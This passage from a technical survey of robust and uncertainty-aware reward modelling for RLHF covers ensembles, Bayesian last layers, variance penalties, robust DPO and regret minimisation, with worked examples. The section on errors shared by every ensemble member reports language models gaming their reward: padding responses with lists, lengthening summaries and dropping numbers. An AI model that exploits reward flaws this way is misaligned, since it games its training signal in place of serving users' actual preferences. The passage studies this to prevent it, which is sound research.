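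A reward-model ensemble is only loosely a set of posteriors, because nobody sets a prior or applies Bayes' rule. Each member is in effect a posterior that puts all its probability on one reward function. The most similar classifier is the credal wrapper, whose networks also start from different random values and fit the data about equally well. Averaging the scores treats the members as equally probable, while taking the lowest score treats them as a set without weights.

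The members' scores also need a common zero point. Adding a constant to every score for a prompt leaves the preference probabilities unchanged, so two members could agree on every comparison and still give scores ten points apart. The minimum and variance across members would then be meaningless. Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) prevent this in *Helping or Herding?* by adding a training term that pulls the sum of the two scores in each pair towards zero.

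### A posterior over the last layer

A Bayesian last-layer reward model does have a prior. Like Bayesian REX, it freezes the network that turns its input into a list of features, here called z, and keeps a posterior only over the weights that combine them into a score. *RewardUQ* (2026) describes the usual version, in which the weights have a normal prior and a Laplace approximation replaces the exact posterior with a normal distribution around the most probable weights. If each weight has a prior variance of 1, the covariance of this distribution is the inverse of

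H = I + Σ w (z⁺ − z⁻)(z⁺ − z⁻)ᵀ.

The sum runs over the comparisons, and z⁺ and z⁻ are the features of the preferred and rejected responses. The weight w is at most 1/4, which it reaches when the model gives the two responses equal scores. The standard deviation of a response's score is √(zᵀH⁻¹z).

Suppose that in 400 comparisons the responses differ by 1 on one feature, with w = 1/4, and never differ on a second feature. The variance of the first feature's weight falls to 1/101, while the variance of the second feature's weight stays at 1. If the language model then finds a response with a value of 3 on the second feature, the standard deviation of its score is at least 3. The reward model's scores are therefore uncertain for responses that differ from the training pairs in ways the features can represent.

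The Laplace approximation takes little enough computation to add after ordinary training. *Efficient Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback via Bayesian Preference Inference* (2025) applies it to a final layer of about 512 parameters. Yang and colleagues applied it to more weights, those in the small "LoRA" adapters that fine-tuning adds inside the network. In their best-of-n tests, ensembles clearly beat a single reward model, and adding a Laplace approximation to each member improved them further.

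*RewardUQ* compared last-layer models with ensembles and a dropout method on held-out preferences. The last-layer model did best in most settings but trailed an ensemble of small scoring networks when both were trained on the UltraFeedback data set. The choice of starting network mattered more than the choice of method, especially for methods that keep that network frozen. Those methods did much better when the network had already been tuned to predict preferences. The comparison did not include reinforcement learning, so it cannot show which method best prevents overoptimisation.

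### Mean, minimum and variance penalty

Coste and colleagues tested three ways to combine the members' scores:

- the mean
- the minimum
- the mean minus c times the variance, where the designer chooses c.

Taking the minimum applies maximin over the ensemble members to each response separately. As with nested tail averages, hedging does not improve the score, because the worst member can change from one response to the next.

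The main experiments used a language model with 1.4 billion parameters, reward models with 44 million and a gold model with 7 billion. In one version, the researchers switched 25% of the preference labels to imitate disagreement between people. For best-of-n sampling with up to 12,500 responses, all three rules raised the final gold score above the average for single reward models, by up to about 30% with clean labels and 75% with noisy ones. With noisy labels, only the mean still led to overoptimisation.

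Under PPO, the minimum and the variance penalty reduced overoptimisation, and adding a small KL penalty of 0.01 eliminated it without noticeably lowering performance. A single reward model needed a KL penalty of 0.2, which lowered its final performance significantly. With noisy labels, the variance between members grew to roughly 2.5 times its starting value when PPO optimised the mean, but rose by only about 20% under the variance penalty. This suggests that optimising the mean drew the language model towards responses that some members overrated.

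Eisenstein and colleagues used human preferences and reached a less favourable conclusion. They pretrained five networks from scratch at each of three sizes, then fine-tuned each network five times. The resulting reward models were about equally accurate on ordinary test data, but two models from different pretraining runs disagreed more than half the time about which of 16 responses was best.

Ensembles worked better when their members came from different pretraining runs. On a summarisation task, best-of-n sampling with a single reward model beat the original language model's summaries 85.3% of the time on average. An ensemble of five fine-tuned versions of one network raised this to 87.3%, and an ensemble of five separately pretrained networks raised it to 90%. Averaging the members' scores was usually the best rule or close to it, and taking the minimum did worse overall. The cautious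 rules were slightly ahead only with smaller reward models on this task, so their advantage in Coste and colleagues' experiments may be partly due to small reward models and noisy labels.

### Errors that every member shares

Reinforcement learning still exploited the ensembles. Eisenstein and colleagues found that about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected responses in their dialogue data contained lists. After training against an ensemble, about half of the language model's responses contained lists. Summaries doubled in length and contained longer passages copied from the source. When the reward was for factual consistency instead, summaries became shorter and left out numbers.

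Every member rewarded these habits, so neither the minimum nor the variance penalty could detect them. For example, people had slightly preferred longer summaries, and training amplified that preference far beyond anything in the data. Eisenstein and colleagues explain that ensembles tend to show uncertainty near the boundary between good and bad responses but can understate it far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong direction. A lower expectation protects only against reward functions in the set, and none in this set penalized lists.

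The choice of evaluator can also hide reward hacking. Evaluation with a larger reward model trained on the same preferences detected less of it than evaluation with a separate language model not trained on them. A gold model that shares the ensemble's mistakes would similarly make the ensemble look safer than it is.

### One worst case behind the three rules

The three rules look unrelated, but Hahami, Zimmermann and colleagues (2026), in *A Unifying Lens on Reward Uncertainty in RLHF*, derive them from a single worst case. Let p be the distribution of a response's reward r, for instance equal weight on each member's score. An adversary may replace p with any distribution Q but pays a price η for each unit of KL divergence from p. The response's cautious score is

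min over Q of { E_Q[r] + η · KL(Q, p) }.

To solve this, let Z be the average of e^(−r/η) under p, and let Q* be the distribution proportional to p · e^(−r/η), which shifts weight towards low rewards. Substituting Q* into the definition of KL divergence gives

E_Q[r] + η · KL(Q, p) = η · KL(Q, Q*) − η ln Z.

Only the first term on the right depends on Q, and it is zero when Q = Q*, so the cautious score is −η ln Z. CVaR also shifts weight towards bad cases, but it caps how much weight each case can gain, whereas here the adversary has no cap and instead incurs a penalty for shifting weight.

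When η is very large, changing p costs too much and the score approaches the mean. When η is close to zero, the adversary puts all the weight on the lowest member and the score approaches the minimum. In between, the score expands as

μ − σ²/(2η) + m₃/(6η²) − …,

where μ is the mean, σ² is the variance and m₃ is the average cubed deviation from the mean. Stopping after two terms gives the variance penalty with c = 1/(2η). This is exact if p is a normal distribution, as it is for a Bayesian last-layer model.

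Hahami and colleagues also derive a version with no adversary. If the probability that a response is good is proportional to e^(r/η), and the uncertain reward r is normally distributed with mean μ and variance σ², averaging over r gives a score of μ + σ²/(2η), so uncertainty raises the score instead of lowering it.

### When two of ten members object

Suppose eight of an ensemble's ten reward models score a response 2 and the other two score it −2. The mean is 1.2, the variance is 2.56 and the minimum is −2.

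| Adversary's price η | Matching c | Exact worst case | Mean minus c × variance |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 10 | 0.05 | 1.06 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.35 | 0.56 |
| 1 | 0.5 | −0.46 | −0.08 |
| 0.4 | 1.25 | −1.36 | −2.00 |
| 0.2 | 2.5 | −1.68 | −5.20 |

At moderate values of c, the variance penalty is too lenient because it ignores how lopsided the scores are. The penalised score equals the lowest member's score at c = 1.25 and falls below every member's score at higher values. Hahami and colleagues divide by one less than the number of members when they calculate the variance, which lowers this threshold to 1.125. At c = 2.5, the rule would prefer a second response that all ten members score −3, although every member scores the first response higher. Maximality would reject the second response under any credal set built from these members.

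If a fraction f of the members score a response d points lower than the rest, the penalised score falls below the minimum when d is greater than 1/(c·f). With c = 0.5, the value that Coste and colleagues used for best-of-n sampling, two members in ten would have to score the response more than 10 points below the others for this to happen.

The danger is greater under the default that Hahami and colleagues suggest, which sets η equal to β, the strength of the language model's KL penalty, though they note that the two play different roles and need not be equal. With β = 0.01, as in Coste and colleagues' PPO runs, c would be 50, and a gap of 0.1 would be enough. Small ensembles also increase the danger, because a variance estimate from five members has a typical error of about 71%.

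### Mixing a normal score with the worst one

*Reward-Robust RLHF in LLMs* (Yan, Lou and colleagues, 2024) uses an objective with the same form as BROIL's, giving weight λ to a nominal reward and 1 − λ to the lowest reward in an uncertainty set. The reward model has five output heads on one shared network, each of which gives a mean and standard deviation for the score. The nominal reward is the mean from the head with the smallest standard deviation.

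They trained a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters and tested it on benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and arithmetic. The table gives the change in average accuracy compared with λ = 1, which uses only the nominal reward.

| Weight on the nominal reward | After 200 steps | After 800 steps |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.4 | +0.99% | +2.42% |
| 0.6 | +1.40% | +2.03% |

Intermediate weights usually did better than the pure worst case, which Yan and colleagues expected to be too conservative. In a separate comparison, training on the lowest score beat training on the highest on 12 of 16 benchmarks, although it improved more slowly at first on some of them.

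Part of the gain may come from the language model learning less. Taking the minimum narrows the range of rewards, and in the extreme case of a constant reward, the model would have nothing to learn. When Yan and colleagues replaced the rewards with uninformative ones, performance fell most with ordinary random rewards, less with the minimum of several random rewards, and least with a constant. A cautious rule therefore protects a good starting model from a useless reward model, but it can slow learning from a useful one. The benchmarks measure ability more than human preference, so they give only indirect evidence about overoptimisation.

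### Caution without a separate reward model

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the language model on preferences without first fitting a reward model. It works because the best policy under a KL penalty of strength β gives each response a probability proportional to its original probability times e^(r/β), where r is the response's reward. A language model's probabilities therefore imply a reward for each response.

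*Robust Direct Preference Optimization for Offline Learning* (Ahmed, Wang and Wang, 2026) lets each reward lie anywhere within some radius of its estimate. In the worst case, every reward is at the bottom of its range, so the robust policy multiplies each response's probability by e^(−radius/β) and rescales. This changes nothing if all the radii are equal. If β = 0.2 and two equally likely responses have radii of 0.1 and 0.5, the second becomes about 0.14 times as likely as the first. A developer can make this adjustment to a finished DPO model without retraining it.

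The radius is larger for responses that are rarely compared with others in the data. Ahmed and colleagues prove that the true rewards lie within these ranges with high probability, provided a chain of comparisons links all the responses. That condition is realistic for a short list of actions but not for all possible text. In a grid world, the robust policy earned a return of 0.609, against 0.570 for ordinary DPO, and violated constraints 73% less often. For a language model with half a billion parameters, Ahmed and colleagues replaced the radius with a score for each case's ambiguity. Accuracy at predicting preferences stayed at 58%, so the evidence of a benefit comes from the grid world.

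Other methods protect against wrong labels. *TPO* (2026) adds a penalty that stops training from pushing preferred and rejected responses ever further apart. *Distributionally Robust Listwise Preference Optimization* (2026) works with rankings of several responses and helps most when those rankings are badly corrupted, especially at the top.

### Worst-case regret

A policy that guards against low rewards may give up too much reward when the reward model is roughly right. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* instead minimises worst-case regret, the gap between the policy's reward and that of the best policy under the same reward function. To produce the worst case, an adversary can change the scores of all the responses to a prompt by a total of at most δ.

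Suppose three responses have learned scores of 3, 2 and 0, and δ = 2. The adversary can lower the policy's value by subtracting 2 points from the policy's most probable response, or raise its regret by adding 2 points to a response the policy gives too rarely.

| Policy (probabilities of the first two responses) | Expected learned score | Worst-case value | Worst-case regret |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
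| Highest score (1, 0) | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| Best worst-case value (0.5, 0.5) | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Best worst-case regret (0.75, 0.25) | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |

The value-robust policy splits its probability evenly between the top two responses. The regret-robust policy also gives some probability to both, but more to the one with the higher score. If the learned scores rank the responses correctly, the regret-robust policy's true value is provably at least as high as the value-robust policy's, even if the scores are wrong.

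During training, the method adds a bonus to responses with high scores and low probabilities, and the bonus can grow as the language model drifts from its starting point. The researchers tested it on a half-billion-parameter language model, using a separate reward model as the gold standard. The table shows each method's highest gold score and its learned score at the same point in training, both as improvements over the starting model. GRPO is a relative of PPO that compares several responses to the same prompt.

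| Method | Peak gold score | Learned score at that point |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Worst-case regret | 1.43 | 2.53 |
| GRPO | 1.27 | 2.80 |
| PPO | 1.20 | 2.35 |
| Ensemble, variance penalty | 1.00 | 2.66 |
| Ensemble, mean | 0.94 | 2.55 |
| Worst-case value | 0.79 | 2.55 |

The researchers attribute the low gold score in the last row to excessive caution. The learned scores complicate this explanation, because a policy held back by caution would be expected to score low on both measures. The value-robust policy's learned score rose as much as the regret-robust policy's, but its gold score improved much less. Both ensembles also did worse than plain PPO, unlike in Coste and colleagues' experiments, so the benefit of ensembles seems to depend on the models and data.

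The advantage of regret also depends on implementation details. A simpler version, which gives the whole bonus to one response, peaked at 1.17, slightly below PPO. The researchers tuned their method's settings using a stronger reward model, and a developer without a gold score would not know when performance had peaked and training should stop.

### Computing costs and use in products

An ensemble of five separate reward models takes about five times as much computing to train and run as one. Separately pretrained members take far more, because the developer has to repeat pretraining for each. According to *Overcoming Reward Overoptimization via Adversarial Policy Optimization with Lightweight Uncertainty Estimation* (2024), even ensembles of LoRA adapters add memory and computation. The ensemble in *Improving Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with Efficient Reward Model Ensemble*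 (2024) saves computation by giving each member its own final layer on one shared network, but this also removes much of the diversity that helped in Eisenstein and colleagues' tests.

The reward model need not use most of the compute. Yan and colleagues used 24 graphics processors, two of them for their five-headed reward model. The regret method adds a few calculations per response but no extra network, and its developers argue that this overhead is negligible.

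The published experiments provide little evidence about commercial products. Eisenstein and colleagues worked at Google, and some of Yan's co-authors worked at the developer Baichuan AI, but neither paper describes a deployed model trained with these methods.
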